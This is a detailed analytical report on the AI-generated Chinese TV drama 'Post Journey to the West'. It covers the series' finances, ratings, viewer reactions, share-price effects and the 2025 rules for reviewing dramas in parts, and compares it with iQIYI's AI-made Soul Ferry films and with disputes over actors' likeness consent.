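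By late October the series had an exclusive title sponsor, Xiuzheng Pharmaceutical, and mid-episode advertisements for a brand of children's medicated patches, 第一财经 reported. Neither price is public. According to the same article, *Yu Dian Qiu* (玉簟秋), one of Mango's conventional period dramas, attracted more than ten brands, and another drama, *Yu Ting Yao* (御廷谣), had eight brands and 47 advertising slots. An AI series needs fewer advertisers because it costs less, but on this evidence advertisers were not yet treating it like a conventional hit.

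Xiaomang began selling soft toys of Sun Xiaosheng and the Little Fat Monkey when the series was released. Li told Yang that collectables and household goods would follow as the story introduced more characters. These sales may not bring in much profit. Mango's online retail business as a whole had a gross margin of only about 6% in the first half of the year. At that rate, it would have to sell some 440 million yuan of goods to recover 27 million. Mango should earn a better margin on toys of its own characters than on goods it buys from others, so the sales needed would probably be lower.

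### Doubts about profit

Mango Excellent Media said in its third-quarter report that the series had proved the commercial chain for AI drama, meaning that the company had taken a project from production through to earning revenue. 刘艺晨 (2026) points out in *芒果超媒前三季度净利下滑近八成，AIGC新故事尚待兑现*, an article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, that the company does not publish separate figures for the revenue, profit or production costs of its AI content. The series had some income, since an advertiser was willing to pay, but this does not show that it made a profit.

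The group's accounts don't show whether the series can make money either. Net profit for the third quarter was 11.6 million yuan, 95% less than a year earlier, but the series was on air for only about a week of that quarter, and the second chapter came out after the quarter ended. CSC Financial's analysts expected the series to have a relatively limited effect on the company's results.

Ren told Liu that Mango TV had treated the series as a strategic project from the start and had not planned it around short-term returns. If the company had wanted only traffic, he said, it could have made something shorter and cheaper. Li was more concerned about money, and told Tencent Tech that a drama's direct responsibility was to avoid losing its investors' money.

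Outside analysts were cautious too. Zhang Yi, head of the market-research firm iiMedia Research, told Yicai Global that hits would take time because they depend on better cooperation between people and AI and on a recovery in the overall video market. Dong Min, secretary-general of the China Video Industry Association, said that the business model was still unproven and that good ratings for this series would not mean all AI dramas could be profitable. He has a point, since Hunan TV gave this series a prime-time slot and publicity that most AI dramas will never get.

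Mango stands to gain more from lower costs across everything it shows. The brokerage Zhongtai Securities estimated that the company could save 1.22 billion yuan on content if AI made up a quarter of its content, according to 第一财经. Mango added 5.52 billion yuan of film and television rights in 2025, according to CSC Financial's note. A quarter of that is 1.38 billion, so if Zhongtai started from a similar sum, it was assuming a saving of nearly 90%. That is much closer to Cai's comparison with the most expensive costume dramas than to the 80% saving over ordinary S-grade series.

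Rival platforms can use the same models, and cheap production may also reduce what each series can earn. Chen Yanyi, a marketing strategist interviewed for the business site Caijing (古月, 2026, *AI长片叩门*), expects viewers to have too much to choose from and to become less willing to pay for a single title than for a membership. Li similarly predicted to Tencent Tech that viewers will set the price once supply far exceeds demand.

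## Ratings, viewers' reactions and the share price

Reports on the first week of *Post Journey to the West* put its audience at 0.27%, 0.33%, more than 1.5% and 150 million. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

A rating is the percentage of all televisions in a measured group, including those that are off, that are showing a programme. An audience share counts only the televisions that are on. If 1,000 homes have a television, 200 have it on at eight o'clock and four of those are watching Hunan TV, the channel has a rating of 0.4% and a share of 2%. A play count is the number of times people started a video. Someone who watches five episodes adds at least five plays, and someone who stops after a minute may add as many as someone who watches to the end.

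### The television audience

Most of the television figures come from two data companies. Yicai Global quoted Huan.TV, while 杨 cited Kuyun (酷云) for the series' first place in its time slot. Such companies usually collect data from internet-connected televisions, so their percentages are of television sets rather than people. More precise figures, apparently also Kuyun's, appear in 小刀's *芒果超媒市值狂涨100亿背后* (2026), written for the technology site DoNews, and 电厂's *芒果超媒涨停背后* (2026), a business commentary on Sina. Hunan TV also published its own summary of the first night, which 上海证券报 (Shanghai Securities News) reported in *首部AIGC上星长剧《后西游记》火了* (2026).

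| Figure | What it measures | Measured or published by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Average rating, 31 August | Huan.TV | Yicai Global |
| 0.33% | Peak rating, 31 August | Huan.TV | Yicai Global |
| 0.3384% | Peak real-time rating, 31 August | Apparently Kuyun | 电厂 |
| 0.3884% | Peak real-time rating, 1 September | Apparently Kuyun | 电厂 |
| 1.7862% | Audience share, 31 August | Apparently Kuyun | 小刀 |
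| Over 1.5% | Audience share as of 22:00, 31 August | Hunan TV | 上海证券报 |

The two peaks for 31 August are almost identical. Either two companies measured the audience separately and got nearly the same result, or reporters received one figure under two names, with the last digits cut off in one version.

Chen wrote in the Global Times of "a peak real-time rating and a market share of over 1.5 percent". A reader could easily take 1.5% for the rating, which would be more than four times too high. Dividing the rating by the share gives the proportion of measured televisions that were on. If the peak rating and the share describe the same moment, that proportion was about 19%. A 1.5% rating with the same share would have required 84%.

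The rankings also differ because they compare the series with different sets of programmes. It came first among provincial channels in its time slot. By 22:00 it was second among provincial channels for the day, ahead of the drama *花开锦绣* and the dating show *If You Are the One*. Huan.TV placed it among the top three prime-time dramas on satellite channels. The provincial rankings exclude the state broadcaster CCTV, which has some of the largest drama audiences in the country.

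According to 21世纪经济报道's *21专访：后西游记导演称AI打通边审边播* (2026), the series came first among provincial channels on Kuyun five times in a row, presumably once for each episode. But Hunan TV is one of the strongest provincial channels, so first place may be normal for whatever it shows at eight. The launch publicity compared the series with other channels' programmes that night, not with Hunan TV's own earlier dramas. Determining whether AI gained or lost the channel viewers would require Kuyun's average ratings for the conventional dramas that ran in the slot before and after.

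The television business, in which it ranked first, is also shrinking. 小刀 points out that at least 75 Chinese television channels closed in 2025, and argues that people who have stopped watching television won't come back for an AI drama.

### Plays on Mango TV

The online numbers were much bigger. The series had 4.24 million plays in its first two hours on Mango TV, according to 介心's (2026) commentary *首部AI长剧《后西游记》上黄金档*, republished by Huxiu. 21世纪经济报道 reported 150 million by the morning of 5 September, and the reported total passed 200 million by 6 September.

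With five episodes out, 200 million plays is an average of 40 million an episode. Fewer people may have watched each one, because the total could include repeat viewings, restarts and people who looked for a minute to see what an AI drama was like. Nobody can convert the total into a rating, or add it to one, without knowing how many people watched both on television and online. The proportion of viewers who finished the first episode and went on to the fifth would be more useful.

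### Praise and complaints

Some people objected to the series before they could have seen an episode, judging it on the publicity material and the idea. On 29 August, two days before the premiere, 王培驊 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in *沒真人演員！中國推「全AI長劇」黃金時段播出 陸網傻眼*, that many Chinese internet users thought the series looked closer to animation than to television drama and that AI characters lacked the emotional force of live actors.

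The animation complaint continued after the premiere. 介心 quotes one viewer who thought the series should be called a cartoon, not a television drama. The label affects what people compare the series with, since viewers who expect a drama compare the faces with actors' faces. But calling it animation would not have satisfied everyone, because others complained that the expressions and movements were worse than in ordinary computer animation.

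Viewers who liked the drama mostly praised its visuals. Chen reported enthusiasm for the images, which recall traditional Chinese painting, and for the new world invented around a familiar story. 电厂 describes some viewers who had expected the roughness of most AI video and were surprised by how polished the images looked and how smoothly the characters moved.

Most viewers who criticised the acting found the faces and movements stiff. 小刀 also quotes complaints that the series had a strong "AI flavour" and that its Flower and Fruit Mountain had less life than in the classic versions. There were also mistakes. One viewer noticed that in the opening of the first episode an old woman, Granny Qingluo, climbs some steps empty-handed but has a walking stick at the top. On a film set, a continuity supervisor is employed to catch such errors, though live-action dramas have them too.

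电厂 found another comment on Mango TV from a viewer who had noticed nothing that broke the illusion, but thought the plot was hopeless and couldn't tell what it was meant to do. This complaint is more worrying for the makers because better video models would not fix it. 北京日报 also reported complaints that the story dragged and the emotions were thin, and observed that audiences did not lower their standards for plot and performance just because AI had made the programme.

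Readers of the old sequel novel had a different complaint. The novel uses the pilgrims' story to mock the Confucian, Buddhist and Taoist establishments. According to 介心, critics said the series had lost this satire and had little to do with the book. They also said an added storyline, in which bull demons massacre the inhabitants of Flower and Fruit Mountain, felt forced. One critic used a Chinese idiom about a man who buys a jewel box and hands back the jewel.

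### The scholar's criticism and the director's reply

Zhang Peng, the Nanjing Normal University researcher who found the subtle facial expressions stiff, gave the series credit for its grand mythological scenes. Zhang also told Chen that it marked AI's move from small online shorts into mainstream television. Zhang's deeper objection was that adapting a classic requires drawing on life experience to answer human dilemmas. Zhang thinks AI can build the "visual skeleton" of a sequel but cannot understand the faith, sacrifice and compassion in the original.

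Li Dongshen's answer to such worries is that people wrote the story and controlled the production. This only partly answers Zhang. It shows that Zhang wrongly blames AI for some of the faults, since a thin story by human writers is not evidence of what AI can understand. But it also makes Li and his writers responsible for the plot that viewers complained about. And it does not address the performances, which Seedance largely generated and which have to convey what the writers intended.

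Li told 中国新闻周刊 that he had expected 70% of reviews to be favourable and 30% unfavourable, which he considered decent for a drama. That rate of disapproval was very high by the standards of his documentaries, more than half of which have scores above 9.0. He gave the new series 8.5.

He also predicted that some viewers would hate anything made with AI, some would find the acting and pictures too crude, and some would object to another use of *Journey to the West*. All three objections did appear, but he didn't account for viewers who might have none of them and still find the show boring.

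Nobody has shown that the 70% figure was right. Journalists selected the comments quoted in the press, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post them. 小刀 noted that the series had no score yet on 4 September on Douban, the review site that Chinese audiences consult most. Li found the feedback he was getting too personal to judge from, and planned to collect comments from across the internet and analyse them together. That analysis would still leave out viewers who watched without commenting or switched off, and their opinions may differ a good deal.

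The argument did not trouble Li much. He told 中国新闻周刊 that the great pain of making documentaries is that nobody sees them, and that the controversy was already a victory.

### How much of it was curiosity

Controversy helps the channel only if people keep watching. 北京日报 noticed that most of the discussion on social media was about an AI drama reaching satellite television, not about its plot or characters. People normally argue about the story when a drama is a hit.

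The online publicity figures weakly support the same conclusion. 杨 reported 66 trending topics and 1.96 billion instances of "circulation", a loose measure of how often related material appeared online, on the first day. 21世纪经济报道 put the totals at 258 trending entries and nearly 3 billion instances of circulation by the morning of 5 September. If both reports counted circulation in the same way, about two-thirds of the first five days' circulation came on the first day. The trending topics were spread more evenly, and only about a quarter of them appeared that day.

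Li said that many small investors were following the series. Mango Excellent Media's shares were rising fast that week, and some people who had just bought them may well have watched an episode to see what they had invested in, though there is no way to tell how many did.

The second night's peak rating, however, was about 15% higher than the first's, which is some evidence that viewers did not leave as soon as they had satisfied their curiosity. But a peak shows only the highest point of an evening, so the average rating for each of the five episodes would be a much better guide.

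刘 reports that the series brought young and middle-aged men to an audience that was about 70% female. This is plausible for a fantasy with monkeys, armour and long fights on a platform best known for reality shows and romances. But Mango has not said how many men joined, and it would take a lot of them to change the overall audience. If new male users equal to 1.5% of the existing total signed up, and no women did, men's share would rise only from 30% to about 31%.

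Li told 中国新闻周刊 that membership income on the first day was more than 800,000 yuan, which might indicate how many people were willing to pay. Mango TV's subscriptions brought in an average of about 10.7 million yuan a day in the first half of the year, so this would be about 7.5% of an average day's subscription income. He did not explain how Mango decided which payments were due to the series, or how many of the people paying were new subscribers.

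Even hit shows can lose much of their audience share within weeks. Mango TV's reality show *后会友期*, in which estranged friends travel together, began on 22 October. According to 金融界's *《后会友期》热度衰退，芒果超媒暴跌11%* (2026), its share of full-episode variety-show viewing, as measured by the data company Yunhe, peaked at 77.1%. By 2 December its share had fallen to 26.9%. *Post Journey to the West* went off the air after a week, too soon to tell whether its audience would also shrink.

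The five episodes, a sixth of the planned season, end before the new pilgrims have properly set out, so viewers had not yet had to follow AI characters through a long journey or care about how they changed. 电厂 concluded that the series had shown that people can watch an AI drama in the normal way, and that the hard part would be keeping up the storytelling for 30 episodes. Yicai reported that Mango TV had brought the second chapter forward from the winter holiday to the start of October. That chapter was a better test of demand because it no longer had the novelty of being the first. Judging demand clearly would require average ratings for both chapters from the same company, and the number of first-chapter viewers who returned for the second.

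### The share price

Mango Excellent Media trades on a part of the Shenzhen exchange where a share can rise or fall by at most 20% in a day. On 31 August its shares reached the upper limit 16 minutes after trading opened, 北京日报 reported. Mango TV released the first episode at 18:00 that evening, so the first 20% rise cannot have been a response to the programme, its ratings or its reviews. The shares rose by the limit again the next day.

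| Date | Price (yuan) | Compared with 14.15 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before 31 August | 14.15 | – |
| 31 August | 16.98 | +20% |
| 1 September | 20.38 | +44% |
| 7 September | 22.10 | +56% |
| 11 September | 17.77 | +26% |
| 11 November (day's high) | 38.88 | +175% |
| 3 December | About 27.2 | +92% |

The starting price comes from 小刀, the prices for 7 and 11 September from 刘, and the November high from 金融界. The December price is the company's reported market value of about 50.8 billion yuan divided by its roughly 1.87 billion shares.

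By the end of the first week the shares were up about 50%, which added 13.3 billion yuan to the company's value. They closed even higher on 7 September, the first trading day after the fifth episode, and then fell quickly. At the peak they had gained 7.95 yuan a share, more than a third of it before the first episode came out. On 11 September they were still up 3.62 yuan, about 46% of the peak gain.

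The rise in Mango's market value was far too large to reflect the value of one series. Even the gain that remained on 11 September was worth about 6.8 billion yuan, some 250 times the projected cost of all 30 episodes. Buyers must have expected cheaper production across Mango's business, or hoped to sell their shares to others at a higher price. Shares in companies with no part in the series rose too. 介心 lists the publisher COL among those that rose by the daily limit, and the drama producer Huace gained more than 14%. On the morning after the premiere, 第一财经's rating column said the event and sentiment were driving the market, and that investors still needed to see the ratings and whether audiences accepted the series.

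Li told 中国新闻周刊 that he had argued from the beginning that the series was a strategic project and would certainly lift the share price, although he was surprised that the shares rose by the daily limit on two days. The share price is therefore a poor independent measure of the series' success, because raising it was one of the arguments for making the series.

The shares later rose above their September peak, but most of that rise had other causes. They climbed by the daily limit on 2 November as the reality show *后会友期* became a hit, and 金融界 reported a gain of 64% over eight trading days. Investors were also buying AI-drama and micro-drama companies in general during October and November. If the 64% is measured to the high of 11 November, the shares stood at about 23.7 yuan before the reality-show rally, already above their September peak, and some of that earlier recovery may have come from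 renewed enthusiasm for AI drama.

The shares dropped 11.2% on 3 December, as viewers turned against *后会友期* and media shares fell generally. They were still worth nearly double their price before the premiere, but by then there was no way to tell how much of the rise was due to five episodes of *Post Journey to the West*.

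## The 2025 rule that let an unfinished series go on air

When Hunan TV showed the first five episodes of *Post Journey to the West*, Li Dongshen had not finished writing the season. Under the ordinary rules for Chinese television drama, an unfinished series could not have aired.

### The ordinary route

A company needs a general licence to make and sell programmes. Until June 2025 it also needed a separate television drama licence, but the NRTA abolished that licence in its Order No. 15 (2025). The company then registers each drama with the authorities, which publish a notice of the project. Under trial norms for drama crews (电视剧网络剧摄制组生产运行规范), a producer should form a crew only after the drama has passed this stage and there is enough money to shoot it.

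The crew then makes the whole series. Shiwen Zhang (2022), in *Guidance and Compliance*, a book on China's entertainment market, explains that the NRTA or a provincial bureau must approve the completed series and issue a distribution licence. Without a licence, nobody may distribute or broadcast the series, and it cannot win awards. Once the licence is issued, the channel sets a date.

This system took shape as private money was moving into television. Liju (2022), who translated drama regulations issued between 1986 and 2015, reads them in light of that change rather than simply as suppression. The drawback for private investors is that the producer has spent nearly all the money before the regulator rules on the finished work and before any viewer has seen it.

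### What the 21 Measures changed

The NRTA announced the 21 Measures on 18 August 2025. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) called the relaxation one of the biggest shifts in nearly two decades, for an industry short of both investment and viewers. The policy also covers foreign programmes and micro-dramas on television, but these are the main provisions for long drama:

| Subject | Earlier position | From August 2025 |
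|---|---|---|
| Length | No more than 40 episodes | 40 as a benchmark, with longer series possible after expert review |
| Gap between seasons | One year | No fixed gap |
| Review of a finished series | 50 days | 30 days |
| Review in parts | Review after completion | A trial for some types of drama |
| Advertising during episodes | Banned for over a decade | New trials |

The details come mostly from Sixth Tone's *To Boost Content, China Eases TV Drama Oversight, Episode Limit* (2025) and from Bamboo Works' *China eases TV drama restrictions*, a summary of Caixin's reporting, and other accounts differ on some of them. Wang's China Daily report, *TV rules relaxed to recapture eyeballs* (2025), describes the 40-episode limit as lifted, but Sixth Tone makes clear that 40 is still the norm. The NRTA introduced the limit in 2020 to stop producers padding their plots for money, after some series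 had run to 100 episodes.

The meaning of the 50-day figure is also unclear. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 gives it as the new maximum for a different step, in which outside experts help review dramas on subjects such as history and medicine. Those experts are now supposed to join the review earlier.

*Post Journey to the West* did not need the extra length, since 30 episodes is what the NRTA had been encouraging. The change to seasons was more useful. In August 2023 the regulator had acted against producers who split a series into parts or seasons to get round the episode limit. A drama that returns every so often with five more episodes somewhat resembles that practice.

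The most important provision was a trial of reviewing dramas in parts, which covered "series, sitcoms, and unit dramas" in Sixth Tone's translation. "Series" is misleading here because the Chinese term that 鉅亨網 gives, 系列剧, normally means a set of separate stories with the same characters, while a drama with one continuous plot is a 连续剧. A unit drama tells one story over a few episodes and then starts another. A reviewer can judge an episode or unit of any of the three covered formats without knowing how the season ends.

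*Post Journey to the West* follows one long quest, so it does not fit neatly into this list. However, its titled chapters make it look more like a unit drama, and the list ends with "and other types", which gives the regulator room to include other formats. Chen describes the policy more broadly, as covering seasonal and serialised dramas.

Regulators still have to approve each episode before it airs, according to Zhou Kui (2026), a researcher at the Communication University of China, in *“边制边审边播”打开电视剧生产新可能*, a commentary for Guangming Daily. Chen's claim that the policy abolished full review before broadcast therefore goes too far. The usual Chinese phrase, 边审边播 ("reviewing while broadcasting"), describes regulators reviewing later episodes while earlier, approved ones are on air.

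鉅亨網 reports that the NRTA and the provincial bureau now review a drama at the same time if it is meant for prime time on a satellite channel or a leading position on a major website. Under that rule, both the national regulator and Hunan's bureau should have reviewed *Post Journey to the West*. Bamboo Works adds that local television stations received some review powers, but doesn't specify which. If these powers covered reviewing a series in parts, Hunan TV could have reviewed a drama from its own group, but there is no evidence that it did.

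### The first five episodes

The first reported use of the trial came a year later. *全AI生成的《后西游记》今天开播 共30集、每集40分钟* (2026), a 快科技 report from the morning of the premiere, called *Post Journey to the West* the first drama approved for the trial. Chen and Zhou also describe it as the first. All of them may be relying on the same publicity, but a rival producer with an earlier claim would have had good reason to dispute this.

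艾 reported that Mango announced the broadcast date on 28 August, only three days before the broadcast. If paying members had early access from the first evening, several episodes must already have passed review. On 17 September Zhou wrote that the episodes after the first five were still in production and that each would go to the reviewers as the team finished it.

None of these accounts gives the date an episode went to the reviewers, names the office that approved it, or describes a change the reviewers requested. Without these details, it is impossible to tell how much faster reviewing a series in parts was than the new 30-day review of a complete series.

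A shortage of material didn't cause the pause after the fifth episode either. Li told 杨 that ten more episodes were ready and could air at any time, depending on the platform's release strategy. He did not say whether they had passed review. By his count, Mango had half a season ready and chose to show a third of those episodes, so the first run tested making and airing a drama at the same time less severely than the publicity implied.

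### Why generated scenes suit review in parts

Zhou attributes the old sequence to the expense of reshoots, which made it sensible to settle as much as possible before broadcast. When another attempt is cheap, the team can make an episode, submit it, air it and use the response while working on the next.

Li bases the same argument on how crews work. He told 杨 that a conventional production brings together many people and has to finish shooting, because it can't stop halfway, broadcast a few episodes and then resume. 21世纪经济报道 headlined its own interview with his view that AI had opened up the procedure.

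His best example is the chief villain, who was the Bull Demon King in the original storyline. Li told Yu that the team replaced him with the Macaque King early in the story's development. If the idea came from the generated crowd scene that Li has described elsewhere, the team already had some footage when it made the change. A live-action director who noticed an extra with more presence than the lead villain would have had to renegotiate contracts, call back everyone who shared a scene with the old villain and reshoot those scenes.

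Li's team had to rewrite the part, draw up a new character sheet and regenerate the affected clips. Human performers still had to record any new lines. At the series' average cost, remaking ten minutes of finished drama would cost about 225,000 yuan, a quarter of an episode's budget but cheap compared with a reshoot.

But the change came before the premiere, so viewers can't have asked for it. It also didn't depend on the 21 Measures, since producers could always alter a drama before submitting it. If it was mainly a change to the outline, a live-action writer could have made it at the same stage at no cost. Li's team also remade the first two episodes before broadcast, which is better evidence that it could afford to discard finished work.

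### Promises to viewers, and changes

In the first week, Li told 杨 that viewers could help decide where the story went because the scripts were incomplete, and that he would certainly change his own plan if one of them suggested a really interesting direction. His team was collecting comments through Mango TV and Hunan TV and would meet the following week to assess them. He told 余 that the team would work viewers' opinions into later episodes and might release its pictures of characters and settings so that people could make their own side stories.

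All of this was about the future. The only specific complaint Li discussed with Yang was that the pace was slow, as might be expected from documentary makers. Li thought the complaint was reasonable, but other viewers had told him the pace wasn't slow, and he doubted that anyone would sit through a long drama paced like a micro-drama. He had not decided what to do.

The only later evidence of a change is the Yangtse Evening Post's report that the team redid three and a half episodes of the second chapter. At the average cost, that work would come to about 3 million yuan. Redoing an episode could mean tightening its pace, regenerating stiff faces or changing the plot, and only changing the plot would be the shared storytelling that Li had promised. Viewers saw only the new versions, but Mango could show what changed by releasing a few of the discarded scenes.

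Li told Yang that he would keep the values he wanted the series to convey and would not distort the classic, but he was otherwise unusually relaxed about the series. He now regards it as a product rather than a work, and said the team could simply speed it up if viewers found it slow.

Zhou is warier of this, pointing out that serials and comics in other countries have long changed course because of ratings, popularity polls and readers' letters, and that this doesn't automatically improve them. Comments show what people like at the moment. A slow-burning character or a carefully prepared reversal may look like a mistake until it pays off, and a writer who responds too quickly will cut it. The risk is greater when the ending doesn't exist yet, because the writer can't be sure the setup will pay off.

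### Less money at risk, and less certainty

Speed is the main attraction for Li, who told 杨 that the public mood behind a drama can change during a conventional production. Hu Xiang, a researcher at the NRTA's development centre, gave 鉅亨網 a similar reason for the 21 Measures as a whole, saying that short dramas, games and live-streaming were quickly changing audiences' tastes.

The procedure can also limit losses. On this series' projected budget, a producer who made only five episodes and stopped after a bad reception would spend 4.5 million yuan instead of 27 million. Mango gave up part of that benefit by making half the season first. A live-action producer could in principle save more. The Mango chairman's comparison with S-grade drama implies a cost of 4.5 million yuan an episode, so the producer would spend 22.5 million yuan before the first public test instead of 135 million. The actual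 saving would be smaller, because sets and leading actors cost a lot however few episodes the crew shoots.

The same freedom to stop is a disadvantage for the audience. A conventional series has an ending before its first episode airs, even if the channel later drops it. Viewers of *Post Journey to the West* waited about a month between the first two chapters, which together make up ten of the planned 30 episodes. The procedure doesn't require Mango to make the other 20.

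Zhou observes that reviewers could approve every part of a series and still find the whole unacceptable, since the meaning of a character's fate or of the central theme may depend on the ending. He therefore wants regulators to examine the outline, character relationships, values and overall direction more thoroughly before production, then use the later reviews to check that the drama has kept to them. That would be difficult to combine with Li's offer to change the story if a viewer had a better idea, because an outline fixed more firmly at the start would leave the audience less to influence.

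Reviewing a series in parts does not make censorship lighter. 艾 and TechNode both note that later episodes can change in response to viewers and to official review, which producers can't ignore. Bamboo Works reports that some content would still be unlikely to pass under the new policy, including adaptations of novels about love between men. If a series' twelfth episode fails review, the first five may already have aired and set up its story.

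Advertisers, channels and rights buyers normally sign contracts for a finished series, and Zhou says they will need new terms for one that arrives in batches. If the makers keep revising the series, someone must also decide whether the first broadcast, a corrected repeat or the overseas version counts for registration, copyright and the archive.

These difficulties may help explain why there appear to be no reports, as of early December 2026, of a live-action series using the procedure. The cost of reshooting cannot be the whole explanation, because a sitcom with a small regular cast and permanent sets could stop and start fairly easily, and sitcoms are on the NRTA's list. Producers have not lost interest in drama in general. Guangming Daily's *好风凭借力，国剧向暖正当时* (2026) credits the 21 Measures with freeing up the industry and reports that registrations of new dramas rose 24% between May and June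 2026. A single month's rise is weak evidence that the measures had this effect, and registration is only the first step of the ordinary route, which a producer can still follow to the end.

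## The Soul Ferry films and the position of actors and crews

On 22 August 2026, nine days before *Post Journey to the West* premiered, the streaming platform iQIYI released two AI-made films, *Soul Ferry: Butterfly Dream* (灵魂摆渡·蝴蝶梦) and *Soul Ferry: Heavenly Maiden's Dream* (灵魂摆渡·天女之梦). They are prequels to *Soul Ferry*, a supernatural web series that began in 2014. Unlike *Post Journey to the West*, which had no recognisable actors' faces, the films relied on the faces of the series' stars, Yu Yi, Liu Zhiyang and Xiao Yin. The three actors allowed the producers to generate younger versions of them and recorded the voices themselves. A third film, *Princess's Dream* (公主之梦), came out that autumn.

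### Young faces and older actors

In *当12年的“灵魂摆渡”IP拥抱AI创作 对话郭靖宇*, an interview for Cover News (李, 2026), the films' artistic director, Guo Jingyu, said he used AI because the script was about the characters' youth and the actors had grown too old to play it comfortably. He also wanted scenes such as a battle between two dragons, which would otherwise have required a green-screen shoot and months of effects work. Production began in about May, and the team finished both films in under four months.

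The makers had to decide how young the actors should look. According to 詹锡伟's (2026) Yangcheng Evening News report, *AI重现《灵魂摆渡》前世*, they used Liu's and Xiao's faces from 2013, when the first season was in production, and Yu's from a spin-off film he made in 2017. Guo said they wanted to match the faces audiences remembered best, rather than show the actors at their most attractive. The director, Ding Kuan, reproduced the mole on Liu's face and asked Xiao for photographs from her teens. Yu joked that the model had even copied the bags under his eyes.

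The team used motion transfer, in which software extracts a person's movements from a recording and applies them to a generated figure. If a character has to hesitate before answering, someone can perform the hesitation, so the operator doesn't have to describe it in words. This ought to help with showing an emotion develop from one clip to the next, which Li Dongshen considered an unsolved problem on *Post Journey to the West*.

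It is less clear whose movements the team transferred. iQIYI's launch announcement, preserved in 财讯网's *AIGC网络故事片再上新！爱奇艺《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”系列电影8月22日播出* (2026), credits the three actors with the voices and mentions motion transfer without naming a performer. Yu told the launch audience that this was not a "pure AI drama", because it combined the actors' personalities, motion capture and dubbing. That suggests the stars did at least some of the acting, though the technique would work just as well if a stand-in performed the movements and appeared on screen with the star's face.

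### What the films earned

By 1 September the first two films had taken more than 6 million yuan, according to *《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”AIGC网络故事片分账票房破600万* (吴, 2026). By mid-November all three together had passed 14 million, and each had recovered its production cost in its first week, according to *爱奇艺延长AIGC电影分账补贴至2027年6月 持续支持AI精品影视创作* (北京商报, 2026), a report on an iQIYI announcement. The first two films earned about 550,000 yuan a day in their first 11 days, but the daily average fell to about 100,000 over the next 11 weeks, even with a third film.

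iQIYI has not published the budgets. If the takings are what the producers received, the first two films must have cost less than 6 million yuan between them. Each runs for more than an hour, so the cost was under 50,000 yuan a minute. That ceiling is about twice what *Post Journey to the West* cost, and the true figure could be well below it.

These are clearer signs of profit than Mango has given for its series, but "takings" here means the income iQIYI credits to a film, not ticket sales. iQIYI pays the producers a percentage of that income. For an exclusive film, the rate is 80% on income of up to 1 million yuan, 100% between 1 and 5 million, and 120% above 5 million. Films made entirely with AI get a 20% subsidy on top, which iQIYI has extended to June 2027. A successful AI film can therefore earn its producers more than the income iQIYI credits to it. iQIYI also co-produced the *Soul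 Ferry* films, so it was paying some of this money to its own project.

Audiences seem to have liked the films. 北京青年报's *硬核AI影视如何炼成* (2026) reports a user score of 8.6 for *Butterfly Dream* on iQIYI, the highest of the year for an online film there. The first season of the series has 8.8 on the same platform, according to a bilingual NetEase post on the film's announcement in April. But people who chose to watch a *Soul Ferry* prequel were probably fans already, and much of the praise comes from publicity. 中国网's *《灵魂摆渡》浮生梦系列AIGC网络故事片口碑热度双爆* (2026), which quotes delighted viewers at length, is labelled as promotion.

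### What an actor agrees to

iQIYI had learned in the spring how sensitive actors were about consent. On 20 April it announced a database of performers for AI productions and said that more than 100 had joined. Zhang Ruoyun's studio replied that he had never signed any AI authorisation and that it was taking legal action. Representatives of Wang Churan, Li Yitong and Yu Hewei issued similar denials, as TechNode's *iQIYI's AI Artist Library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* (2026) reported.

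The trouble arose partly because people understood the database differently. The China Daily report *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate* (Jiang, 2026) describes a plan under which actors could authorise digital doubles. An iQIYI vice president, Liu Wenfeng, then said the company was "not currently licensing the likeness of actors" but helping them and AI creators make contact, according to AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site iQIYI debuts AI actor database*. An actor who agrees to hear offers has not agreed to appear in anything, so a list that mixes the two will overstate how many have consented to appear.

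The three *Soul Ferry* actors gave much more definite consent. They knew the story and the characters, recorded the dialogue, and appeared at the launch to promote the work. But the published accounts omit the terms of the licence. Zheng Wenjie, the pseudonym of a production company's head of AI, told China National Radio's *AI短剧频频被指“融脸”* (2026) that a contract should specify where and for how long the producer may use a face, and whether the producer may alter it or train a model on it.

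Each of those terms could matter to the *Soul Ferry* cast. The producers altered Xiao's face by generating her as a girl. They used the same three actors in three films, and once they have built a convincing young Liu, they would need little from him for a fourth beyond his voice, or not even his voice if the contract allowed a synthetic one. Actors who return to a conventional set have to be paid again, but actors who license their faces are paid for each use only if the contract provides for it.

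Training a model on actors' pictures is harder to control than attaching the pictures to each request, because training changes the model's internal settings and nobody can simply take the pictures out again. A producer that only attaches the pictures can delete them when the licence ends. After training, a promise to stop using an actor's face would be difficult to keep or to check.

Li Dongshen's team used real faces and voices to keep the rights traceable, not to bring back familiar performers. The characters are mostly monkeys, so viewers could not have recognised the people whose faces served as references. If someone claimed that Sun Xiaosheng's face or voice was stolen, Mango could show where it came from. According to Tencent Tech, Li thinks AI may eventually make such claims easier to settle, because software should be able to examine the prompts and reference pictures behind a character.

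Neither Li nor Mango has said who the people were, what they earned, or whether their permission extends to a second season. This may never cause a dispute when the characters are monkeys, but Mango's planned dramas with lifelike human characters will need more careful terms, since a viewer might recognise the person used as a reference.

### Faces used without permission

AI producers often want a real face because it helps a character look the same from clip to clip. Lin Xi, who runs a studio, told the Beijing Evening News (北京晚报) that the quickest way to do this is to collect photographs of a real person from several angles and give them to the model as a fixed reference. The newspaper's *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般* (2026) reports that some makers used such photographs of actors, online personalities and members of the public without asking them.

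In March 2026 a commercial model who works as Qihai (七海) said that the AI micro-drama *Peach Hairpin* (桃花簪) had used her likeness. A villainous shopkeeper in the drama looked very much like her in a 2024 video about beauty spots, including the mole. The drama was removed from the platforms, but her lawsuit was still undecided in late November. From June, she and her followers found more characters in advertisements for AI dramas who looked very similar to her but not identical.

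Qihai suspects that the makers trained a model on her pictures, and that anyone who asks for a villainess with a mole may now get a face like hers. She may be right, but a resemblance alone doesn't prove it. Models tend to produce conventionally attractive faces, many women have moles, and she will hear about more lookalikes if her followers are looking for them.

In likeness cases, Chinese courts mainly ask whether people can recognise the person shown. Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University of China, told China National Radio that this makes a traditional face swap fairly easy to judge, since the swap keeps most of one person's features. In what the industry calls face blending (融脸), a model combines features from many people. A court can find infringement if one of them is still recognisable, but it may not if the features are thoroughly mixed, even when the makers used that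 person's photographs without permission. China's rules on generative AI separately cover whether a company can train a model on people's photographs. They require lawful sources and normally consent for personal information.

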